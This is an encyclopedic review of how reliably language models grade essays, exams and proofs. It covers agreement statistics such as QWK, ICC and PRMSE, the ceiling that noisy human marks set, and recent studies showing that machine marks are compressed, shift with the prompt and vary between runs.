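# Reliability of language models as graders and interviewers of human reasoning

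## What would make a machine grader reliable?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Because these programs can take in an essay and return a mark with comments, teachers, exam providers and employers have begun to use them to judge how well people reason. The models mark essays, exam answers and mathematical proofs, and they also conduct oral exams and job interviews. How far to trust the results is largely a question of measurement, and education researchers had studied the same question about human markers for a century before language models arrived.

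A machine grader is a language model that gives a mark or a verdict on a person's finished answer. An AI interviewer is one that questions a person and chooses its follow-up questions from the replies. Anyone who doubts a grader's mark can have someone else mark the same answer, but an interviewer helps to produce the evidence. If it drops a line of questioning too early with one candidate and gives another a hint, the transcripts will misrepresent what the two people know, and even a flawless marker would still get the result wrong.

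*A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) follows the education researcher Dylan Wiliam in tracing assessment error to the choice of questions, the candidate's state on the day and the scoring. Wiliam holds that the choice of questions is usually the largest source. A machine grader adds error only in scoring, but an AI interviewer can also add it through the questions it asks. A 1951 study of school entrance essays gives a sense of how large these errors can be. When a team of four markers marked the same essays again, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.94. When the children wrote a second essay a week later, the marks for the two essays correlated at 0.86 with a team of six markers and 0.69 with a single marker.

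### Scoring software before language models

Automated essay scoring began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade, created by the psychologist Ellis Page. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* lists IntelliMetric, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor and e-rater as the three major products since 1990. Programs of this generation computed proxies, which are measurable features of a text that tend to go with good writing. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, owns e-rater and has used it since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version, which used a small set of features and could apply one scoring model to every essay question in a test.

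Page raised the objection in 1966 that a shrewd student might put the proxies into an essay deliberately. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, studied how E-Rater could fail as the only marker of a high-stakes test, and the team's later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (2014), mentions warning flags that ETS added as a result. The critic Les Perelman built a program that fills incoherent prose with the right proxies. He recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that its essays could earn high scores from several scoring engines. ETS researchers reported in 2018 on a filter that catches these essays.

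From the 2010s, neural networks replaced the hand-picked features. Developers took a pretrained language model such as BERT and trained it further on thousands of essays that people had scored. Prompting came next. A teacher gives a general-purpose model the essay, perhaps with a rubric (written marking criteria), and asks for a mark, with few or no scored examples. Early results were poor. In 2023 Mizumoto and Eguchi got agreement of only 0.39 from a GPT model on essays by learners of English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.62 once they added hand-built linguistic features. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, still favours purpose-trained scorers wherever enough scored essays exist, though the comparisons behind that judgement date from 2023 to 2025 and so involve older models.

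### Reliability, validity and fairness

Reliability is the extent to which the same work gets the same mark across repetitions, raters and conditions. Validity is the extent to which the mark reflects the ability that the test is meant to measure. Imagine a program that awards one point for every twenty words. Run it a thousand times and it will return the same mark a thousand times, and any two copies of it will agree exactly. It is also a bad marker of essays, since a student can double the mark by padding. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, use essay length as their extreme case of a reproducible but meaningless measure, and they add a consequence that takes longer to show: if a marker rewards long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. (Both work for No More Marking, a company that sells AI judging of schoolwork.)

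Marks can be consistent without being valid, but marks that change with the marker or the day cannot measure anything well. In classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, the highest possible validity is the square root of the reliability, so a test with reliability 0.81 can correlate with the underlying ability at 0.9 at most. In practice, raising reliability can also lower validity. An exam board that tightens its mark scheme will usually get more consistent marks, but Meadows and Billington point out that a good answer the scheme does not cover then earns nothing.

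A grader must also be fair, giving equal marks to work of equal quality whoever produced it. A grader that marked perfectly except for taking three points off each second-language writer would be unfair, yet its marks would be highly repeatable and correlate very well with a careful human marker's.

### The measures of agreement

Most studies compare machine marks with a reference grade, which is a mark given by one human or agreed on by several. The simplest measures are exact agreement, the share of scripts on which the two marks are identical, and adjacent agreement, the share on which they fall within a set tolerance, often one step of the scale. Adjacent agreement is easy to get on a four-point scale. Exact agreement can also be misleading when nearly everyone gets the same mark. The measurement researcher Steven Stemler showed that two judges can agree on 96 per cent of cases while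 their marks correlate at only 0.39.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the machine's mark and the reference grade. Signed bias is the average of the machine's mark minus the human's, so a negative figure means the machine marks low on average. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Spearman's correlation does the same with the marks' ranks.

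Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for luck. If pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ the share that two markers would reach by chance, given how often each awards each mark, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so that 0 means no better than chance. Plain kappa treats a near miss and a wild one alike. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

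QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here i and j are positions on a scale of K marks, Oᵢⱼ is the share of scripts that got i from one marker and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were paired at random.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of marks that comes from real differences between the scripts, rather than from differences between markers or leftover error. Its versions differ in whether they count a constant difference in severity between markers, and in whether they describe a single marker or the average of a panel. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of markers, even when some marks are missing.

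### One set of marks, nine measures

Suppose a human marker gives five scripts 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a machine gives the same scripts 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66. The machine gets the order and the average right, but it compresses the marks, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. A 10-point gap between two scripts in the human's marks shrinks to 3 points in the machine's. Under the usual British degree classes, where 70 earns a First, the human awards two Firsts and a Third, while the machine awards no Firsts or Thirds.

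| Measure | Value | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | The machine's marks span 12 points, the human's 40 |
| Signed bias | 0 | Errors of +14 and −14 cancel |
| Slope of machine on human marks | 0.3 | Any constant shift, and any scatter around the line |
| MAE | 8.4 | Who gains and who loses; the middle script has no error at all |
| Exact agreement | 20% | A miss of 7 counts the same as a miss of 14 |
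| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | The same, and the perfect rank order |
| QWK | 0.55 | Whether the fault lies in order, spread or severity |
| ICC (single marker, absolute agreement) | 0.60 | The same |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval scale) | 0.60 | The same, and which of the two markers is at fault |

The QWK is 1 − 98/218, or about 0.55. The 98 is the mean of the squared gaps between the paired marks (196, 49, 0, 49 and 196). The 218 is the mean squared gap when every human mark is paired with every machine mark, which equals the variance of the human marks (200) plus that of the machine's (18). A machine that gave every script the human mark plus 18 points would also have a QWK of about 0.55, and an exam board could correct its marks by subtracting 18.

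The scale used to calculate a QWK also needs checking. The QWK of 0.55 is based on distances in points. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, instead count steps between the marks that occur in the sample, which gives 0.73 for the same ten marks. They also report a normalised QWK, which divides the QWK by the highest value possible given the two mark distributions. For the five scripts, the normalised QWK is exactly 1 because no reordering of the machine's marks could improve the match.

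The example is tidier than real data but plausible. Across three UK universities, Corsi and colleagues found slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 for three models whose marks barely changed on repetition. A university would therefore learn almost nothing about what is wrong with such a grader by running it again. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues more generally that human labelling errors tend to be random, and so show up as disagreement when someone repeats the work, whereas machine errors tend to be systematic. The chance-corrected measures come from the study of human raters and were not designed to detect an error that every repetition reproduces.

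### How well human markers agree with one another

In 1912 Starch and Elliott gave copies of one English paper to 142 teachers, who returned marks from 50 to 98 out of 100. Marks in mathematics varied even more, contrary to what the two researchers expected. They thought this was partly because some teachers took off marks for untidy work. Professional examiners have since marked more consistently, at least where questions have definite answers. When Roger Murphy compared original marks with re-marks in British school examinations of the 1970s, the correlations for mathematics papers ran from 0.98 to 1.00, while the lowest for an English paper was 0.73.

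Human markers agree less on university essays. Studies of machine marking tend to cite Donald Laming's 1990 analysis of a university examination that pairs of markers had marked blind, which found correlations between the two markers of 0.47 to 0.72. Corsi and colleagues quote that range. But 0.47 is too high a floor for human performance, because the range covers only one of the two years Laming examined. In the other, as Meadows and Billington report, the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.37, and Laming concluded that the marking was too imprecise to support the degree classes awarded.

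Chris Dracup's 1997 analysis of a psychology degree found that first and second markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and had no significant correlation on some small optional units. When Dracup averaged each student's marks over all units, however, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.93, and most students' overall results were probably within two per cent of their true scores, because errors on single pieces of work had largely cancelled out. But averaging does not reduce the error in the mark for a single disputed essay, which can be large. Brooks (2004), in *Double Marking Revisited*, describes an experiment in which 14 experienced psychology examiners marked the same six scripts, and one essay got 85 from one examiner and 50 from another.

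Graders whose marks correlate highly can still award different grades. A 1992 study of school coursework found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between moderators in English and mathematics, yet about a fifth of the candidates would have changed grade on the re-mark. Graders also often differ from their own earlier scores. When readers at California State University unknowingly scored the same two essays a year apart, on a six-point scale, they gave the identical score only 20 per cent of the time.

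British examiners tried to make marking more reliable mainly by using more markers. In 1949 Stephen Wiseman had four people mark each composition independently, added up the marks, and claimed reliabilities of up to 0.946. A critic, Roy Cox, called this "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". The statistician Albert Pilliner replied that this was true only when each marker was consistent with himself but agreed poorly with the others. If the markers agreed fairly well, he argued, the total expressed a real consensus. Cox's worry applies more strongly to a machine, which can be far more consistent with itself than any examiner.

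### Why noisy human marks limit the result

Classical test theory treats an observed mark X as a true score T plus an error E. The true score is the average that the script would get from an unlimited supply of markers. Reliability is then the share of the variance in marks that comes from true scores:

ρ = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

A perfect machine grader would return the true score, T, every time. The covariance of its marks with human marks, T + E, is var(T), because the error E is unrelated to the true score. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the human marks. So if that reliability is 0.5, a perfect grader will correlate with human marks at about 0.71, and better engineering can't raise that figure. Uto shows that nearly the same limit applies to QWK when the machine's marks have the right average and spread.

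The choice of reference grade matters just as much. Many benchmarks use the average of two human marks, which halves the error variance. If two markers correlate at 0.50, each has a reliability of 0.5 and their average has a reliability of 0.67, so a perfect machine's correlation with the reference grade rises to 0.82. A machine exactly as error-prone as one human marker will correlate with the average at √(0.5 × 0.67), or about 0.58. Comparing this 0.58 with the human–human figure of 0.50 makes the machine look better than a human marker, although the two are equally reliable.

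Uto found almost these numbers in real data. ELLIPSE is a public collection of essays by English learners, each with two human scores. Human–human QWK averages 0.50 over six traits of writing, the level to expect from a machine with human-sized errors is 0.58, and the ceiling for a perfect machine is 0.82. A standard BERT scorer got 0.54, which is above human–human agreement, the customary comparison, but below Uto's benchmark of 0.58. A stronger trained system reached 0.69 on a somewhat different split of the data, which is above that benchmark but well below the ceiling.

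Noise in human ratings also makes results from different datasets hard to compare. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, simulated 10,000 responses with known true scores, 200 human raters and 25 scoring systems. One system's scores correlated at about 0.91 with the true scores, but at 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed poorly and 0.86 with the average of two who agreed well. Subtracting machine–human agreement from human–human agreement, a common adjustment for this noise, did not help much because it still ranked some nearly perfect systems below middling ones.

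The statistic they recommend, proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), estimates how well the machine predicts the true score, T. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the machine's mean squared error against T to the variance of T. T cannot be observed, but developers can estimate its variance if two independently chosen raters score at least some of the responses. Developers of language-model graders have begun to use PRMSE. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports it beside QWK, on the ground that QWK counts every departure from the human score as an error.

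Noise in human marks can look like compression in the machine's marks. When the perfect machine's marks are plotted against those of one human marker, the slope equals ρ, so at a reliability of 0.5 the machine seems to give 5 points for every 10 the human gives. This happens because many of the scripts with the highest human marks were marked above their true score, and a machine that returns the true score looks harsh on them. Noise can't explain the compression in the five-script example, because the correlation there was perfect. In real marks, a slope of 0.3 probably reflects both noise and compression. Noise could explain all of it only if the reliability of the human marks were as low as 0.3.

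All of these corrections assume that human errors are random and independent. Uto warns that if markers share a bias, averaging will not remove it, and the true ceiling may be lower than the formula gives. The corrections also need scripts with two independent marks, which universities often do not keep. Corsi and colleagues studied assignments with one moderated mark each, so they had to rely on Laming and Dracup for a human benchmark.

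## How closely do machine grades match human grades?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's judgements matched human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. The result did much to popularise LLM-as-judge, the use of a language model to rate or compare answers. But chatbots wrote the answers in the study, and the human judges chose between answers rather than marking each one.

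MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of chatbots' answers and either picked the better one or called a tie, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner, they agreed 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two humans and 50 per cent for guessing. The 85 per cent figure leaves out more than a third of the comparisons, in which one side called a tie or GPT-4 picked a different winner when the answers were swapped. With those cases counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66 per cent of the time and two humans agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

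GPT-4's agreement with humans when comparing chatbots is weak evidence that its marks would match theirs, partly because many of the choices were easy. GPT-4 agreed with the humans about 70 per cent of the time when two chatbots were close in quality, and nearly always when one was far better. Students on the same course seldom differ as much as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 do.

Choosing between two answers also does not test how a machine uses the marking scale. The machine in the five-script example above would agree with the human marker on all ten possible pairs but still award no Firsts. Zheng's team had GPT-4 score single answers out of ten, but compared those scores with human judgements only by checking which of two answers scored higher.

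The voters could also choose whichever answer they liked better, whereas a grade for reasoning has to depend on whether the reasoning is sound. GPT-4 was poor at checking this on ten mathematics questions, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on at least one problem it could solve on its own. It failed in 3 of 20 trials when it first solved the problem without seeing the chatbots' answers and could then refer to its own solution.

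### Essay scoring up to 2025

Studies vary widely in how closely they find machine grades match human grades. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which it was recorded, and correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 in another 22. Many of the studies fell short of 0.70, the minimum QWK with human raters that ETS researchers proposed for scoring programs in 2012.

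Results varied almost as much within some studies as between them. One 2024 study reported QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of essays. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall figure because some researchers published only the best of dozens of results, while others published an average or a range. They had the impression that agreement was higher when the model had a detailed rubric and sample essays, and higher on public datasets than on ordinary classroom work, but they tested neither pattern statistically.

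Most of this evidence is now out of date, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were by far the most common models. Fifty-five of the 65 studies used writing tasks from language teaching, and only seven used essays meant to show knowledge of a subject.

### Three universities and three models

Corsi and colleagues tested newer models on work that counted towards degrees. They collected 761 psychology assignments from 50 modules at the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. Staff had already marked them on the usual British scale of 0 to 100. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same assignments without seeing any scored examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and measured agreement on the other 608.

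| University | Assignments tested | Best QWK, models averaged | Best QWK, single model | That model's rank correlation | Same degree class | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 0.609 (GPT-5.4) | 0.67 | 59% | 5.0 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 0.409 (Claude) | 0.46 | 48% | 5.9 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 0.334 (Claude) | 0.43 | 37% | 8.3 |

None of these QWKs reaches 0.70. Averaging the three models' marks gave the highest QWK at each university, but the gain over the best single model was only about 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance. No model was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. *Evaluating large language models for AI-assisted grading* (Saez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on assignments from a course in data analytics and machine learning,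 and another model, DeepSeek-R1, came closest to the instructors' grades.

Corsi's team wrote 27 prompts by combining three settings, with three options for each. They gave the model no rubric, a short version with the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric. They left out information about past marks, included the share of assignments that usually got each grade, or included that share and warned the model against bunching marks in the middle. They told the model to give a mark directly, score each criterion separately, or decide on a degree class first.

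The choice of prompt mattered more for Gemini than for GPT-5.4. Gemini's root-mean-square error (similar to MAE, but with more weight on large misses) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points across prompts, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. The full rubric helped none of the models and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling the models the usual share of each grade reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a point. The warning against bunching helped none of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate. The best prompt also differed between universities, but it was chosen using only 27 complete assignments at Cambridge and 32 at Nottingham, so those differences may be noise.

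### Compression

All three models gave marks that clustered around 61. For each extra 10 points in the human mark, the machine mark rose by 3.0 points with Claude, 2.7 with Gemini and 2.5 with GPT-5.4. The errors were largest at the two ends of the scale. On average, work that the human markers put below 50 came out 11.6 points too high, and Firsts came out 11.9 too low. Work in the 50s came out 2.9 points too high, work at 60 to 64 came out 1.7 too low, and work at 65 to 69 came out 3.9 too low.

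Some of this compression must come from noise in the human marks, which can make even a perfect grader's marks look compressed. At Cambridge, noise can't explain all of it. GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.67 implies that the human marks have a reliability of at least about 0.45 (0.67 squared), so a perfect grader's marks would spread at least 0.67 times as widely as the human marks. Gemini's spread only 0.46 times as widely. At Manchester Metropolitan, the correlations are too low to support the same argument, and noise could explain much more of the pattern.

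Corsi and colleagues then tried to correct the marks. The simplest correction, adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude, raised its QWK over all three universities from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its MAE from 7.4 to 6.7 points. They next stretched the marks to give them the same average and spread as the human marks, using a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 for the averaged marks. For Claude, this raised the QWK further, to 0.491, but the MAE went back up to 7.6, slightly worse than with no correction. Stretching enlarges mistakes too. If a model puts one of two equally good essays 4 points below the other, doubling the spread makes the gap 8 points.

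There is a more general reason to doubt that rescaling could fix this. A grader that is unsure how good a script is will make the smallest squared errors by staying near the average. If its judgements correlate with the human marks at 0.45, its squared error is smallest when its marks have 0.45 times the human spread. To spread its marks more widely without larger errors, a model would have to rank the work better. Corsi and colleagues may also have added to the compression by choosing the prompt with the lowest root-mean-square error for each model, which favours marks near the average.

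### Errors that the models share

Averaging the three models' marks helped so little because their errors mostly did not cancel out. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19 per cent if the errors were independent. Among assignments with the same human mark, the errors of any two models still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78.

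The researchers conclude that the models share a bias, and that asking a second model to check the first may only reinforce it. They note that the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. I think the warning about using a second model is right, but the evidence for a shared bias is less clear than it looks, because each assignment had only one human mark. Wherever that mark was wrong, three accurate models would all seem to err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Only a second, independent human mark could show whether the disagreement came from a bias in the models or an error by the human marker.

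### Why agreement differed between universities

Compression alone would make agreement highest where most human marks lie near the middle of the models' range, and the results partly fit this. At Cambridge, 53 per cent of the test assignments had human marks in the 60s, compared with 36 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. Another 26 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan were Firsts, and the averaged machine marks for these were 13.8 points too low.

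The averaged machine marks had an MAE of 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues used a Kitagawa decomposition to estimate how much of this gap would disappear if both universities had the same mix of grades. The mix accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.1 points. The other 2.7 arose because the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on work of the same grade. For assignments in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points there and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing, local marking habits or less consistent human marking, and the data do not show which.

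The spread of human marks also affects QWK. The averaged machine marks had an MAE of 5.2 points at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but the QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. Human marks had a standard deviation of 9 points at Cambridge and 7 at Nottingham, so errors of the same size obscured more of the difference between students at Nottingham.

### The features that machine marks follow

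Two markers can give similar marks for different reasons. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the averaged machine marks with 20. The researchers then condensed the features into six components. Together with the university, these components accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in human marks, 32 to 37 per cent of the variation in individual models' marks and 39 per cent of the variation in the models' average marks.

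The last figure is the highest because averaging removes some of each model's random error. Random error in the human marks also lowers the human figure, because no feature of the text can predict it. But this error would account for the whole gap between the human figure and that of even the least predictable model only if the human marks had a reliability of about 0.35.

Longer, more informative assignments got higher marks from both humans and machines, as did those with a richer vocabulary. Sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but had no detectable relationship with the human ones. At Manchester Metropolitan, machine marks followed 29 of the 33 writing features more closely than human marks did. The figure was 27 at Cambridge but only 14 at Nottingham.

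### Questions with definite answers

Agreement can be much higher when a question has a definite answer. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark several kinds of physics work. (Only the first three marked the plots, because the other two could not take images.)

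| Work marked | Number | Rank correlation with human marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with a model solution | 1,151 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| The same questions, without a solution | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| University exam questions, without a solution | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Plots from a computing course | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
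| Short essays, without a marking scheme | 55 scripts | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

Giving the five models a reference solution showed them exactly what to look for and reduced the average error of their combined mark from 12.7 to 8.3 per cent of the marks available. They relied on the solution so heavily that a deliberately false one raised the error to 31.6 per cent. A marking scheme for essays gives a grader much less to check against. When the models received the guidance that the human essay markers had used, their average mark changed by about one point and their ranking of the essays did not improve.

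The high figures in the table probably overstate how well the models would do in a classroom. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the school, textbook and exam questions, because the researchers had no student answers. Most of the school and textbook questions carried only one or two marks, so the grader often only had to tell right from wrong. The plots varied widely in quality, with students' submissions averaging 64 out of 70 and AI-generated ones 41. A grader could rank much of this work correctly just by separating the two groups, much as GPT-4 easily separated strong chatbots from weak ones.

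Models agreed less closely with human graders on real mathematics exams. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six models on 28 undergraduate exams in discrete mathematics. The seven questions included proofs and algorithms, where an incomplete answer can earn partial marks. Under a strict prompt that required complete justification, the average error in the exam total ranged from 12.5 to 18.4 points. A more lenient prompt, which gave credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation, reduced the range to 8.0–13.8 points. These errors are large, given that the human totals spanned only about 30 points. The best models matched the human mark exactly on only 22 per cent of questions.

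The lenient prompt reduced the error for every model. Some improvement was likely, because Sapkota and Murshed had added this prompt after seeing that the strict one produced marks that were too low, and they tested it on the same exam. The lenient prompt did not clearly help the models rank the students. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation with the human totals, 0.58, under the strict prompt, and only 0.34 under the lenient one. But with 28 exams, the 95 per cent interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

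### Essays on which human markers disagree

On physics essays, the models' grades had near-zero correlations with human marks, but the human markers agreed with each other no better. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, and five experienced markers scored every script. The rank correlation between two markers averaged 0.05, and the reliability of a single marker was 0.035. Averaging all five markers raises the reliability to only about 0.15. Even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about 0.39, and a sample of 55 scripts is too small to measure such weak relationships well. These essays were therefore a poor test of anyone's marking, and the result is weak evidence about whether the models recognise a good essay.

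A low average error can be misleading. On the same scripts, the models' combined mark differed from the human average by 13.4 points when they had no help. Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models five sample scripts, from weak to strong, with their human marks. The error fell to 3.2 points, less than half the 6.8-point gap between a typical pair of human markers. The models had learned what marks were typical, but the correlation with the human average was still only 0.03. Because the human averages varied so little, a program that gave every script 66 would probably have done better still, with an error of roughly 2 points.

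### Why some studies find machines harsh and others lenient

Before they saw the samples, the physics models marked the essays about 14 points lower than the human markers did. At the three universities, the models' marks were on average between 0.8 and 4.2 points too low. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) mostly found the reverse in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, published in August in *Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays under four conditions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and condition, the average machine mark was above the human average of 66.1, by as much as 7.3 points.

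Part of the explanation is compression. Across the three universities in the psychology study, the averaged machine marks roughly followed the line

machine mark = 44 + 0.27 × human mark

If the same line held for whole classes, the machine would give an average of about 57 to a class that its teachers marked at 50, and about 63 to a class marked at 70. Teachers would find it too lenient with the first class and too harsh with the second. Kay and colleagues found the same pattern within their sample. Their statistical model predicts that the machine would give about 16 points more than the human mark to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 13 points less to one marked at 80.

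The way the model was used greatly changed its average mark on the same essays, which compression can't explain. When GPT-5.1 Instant had only the rubric and marked each essay separately, it averaged 3.6 points below the human average. When it marked the essays one after another in a single chat, with the same rubric, it averaged 7.3 points above. Kay's team could not explain the rise. They suspected that the marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but did not analyse the sequence of marks to check. When the model was given earlier human marks, with or without the written feedback, its averages were about 2 to 5 points above the human average.

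Models also differ in how harshly they grade under identical instructions. On the physics essays, with no marking scheme, the average error was 9.6 points for Grok 4.1 and 25.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. The human grades could vary too. Each bioscience essay had only one marker, so a different marker could have changed the size of the gap between human and machine grades and, for a single essay, which grade was higher.

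Even one grader can be both harsh and lenient on the same set of essays. The overall mark in the bioscience rubric was a weighted average of seven criteria. When GPT-4o marked the essays separately, its overall marks averaged 1.2 points above the human average, a difference that could be chance, but its presentation marks were 8 points below. In the single chat, its content marks were 16 points above. Across all the conditions, overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it.

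## Does the same answer get the same grade every time?

A machine grader can give the same answer a different grade when someone repeats the request, rewords the instructions or switches to another model. A grader that stays consistent under one of these changes can still be inconsistent under the others. Repetition is the easiest to test, but in recent experiments rewording the instructions and switching models changed grades the most.

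### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a number. At every step it calculates a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw then picks one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw varies. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

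Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 would give an essay 14 with probability 0.6, 13 with probability 0.3 and 15 with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the essay gets 14 every time. If a good examiner would have given the essay 10, the model's grade is 4 marks too high every time.

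In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, temperature made little difference to the errors caused by a false model solution. DeepSeek-V3.2's average error was 36 or 37 per cent of the available marks at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, compared with about 11 per cent when it had the correct solution.

A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical marks either. Companies that host models process many users' requests together in batches, and some models send each token through only part of the network. Yeadon's team note that both can cause small differences between runs. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Flash-Lite mark two university exams five times each at temperature zero. Every mark on the first exam was the same in all five runs, compared with only 59 per cent of marks on the second.

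Some models do not accept a temperature of zero. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 machine-learning students five times. GPT-4.1, which accepts zero, gave 65 per cent of the students the same total in all five runs, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, gave 13 per cent of them the same total, and one student's total varied by 5 points. Temperature probably explains much of the difference, but the two models differ in other ways too.

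### Repeating the same request

Studies of language models as judges have found that some are very inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight models (models with published parameters, which anyone can run) judge the same material three times. On chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 reached the same verdict in all three runs only 61 per cent of the time.

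Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether switching off sampling would help, using a simpler task in which the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source. Switching it off lowered accuracy against human labels by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

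Newer models given detailed criteria can grade much more consistently. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade a handwritten mathematics entrance exam in Belgium. The model decided only whether an answer met each criterion, and ordinary software added up the points. On an exam paper marked out of 40, totals from two runs differed by 0.58 points on average, and the ICC was 0.99. The ICC was this high partly because students' results varied widely, with human marks on that paper ranging from 0 to 37.5.

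Average scores can stay nearly the same when a model regrades the same answers, even if many individual scores change. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored three chatbots' answers five times at a temperature of 0.7. Each chatbot's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by less than 0.002, but 10 to 14 per cent of individual scores changed at least once.

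Counting unchanged marks can also mislead, because it ignores how much the other marks vary. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini gave the same mark in all three runs to 77 per cent of 171 answers, and o3-mini did so for 73 per cent. But the average spread between runs was almost four times as large for o3-mini.

### Claude Code and a handwritten exam

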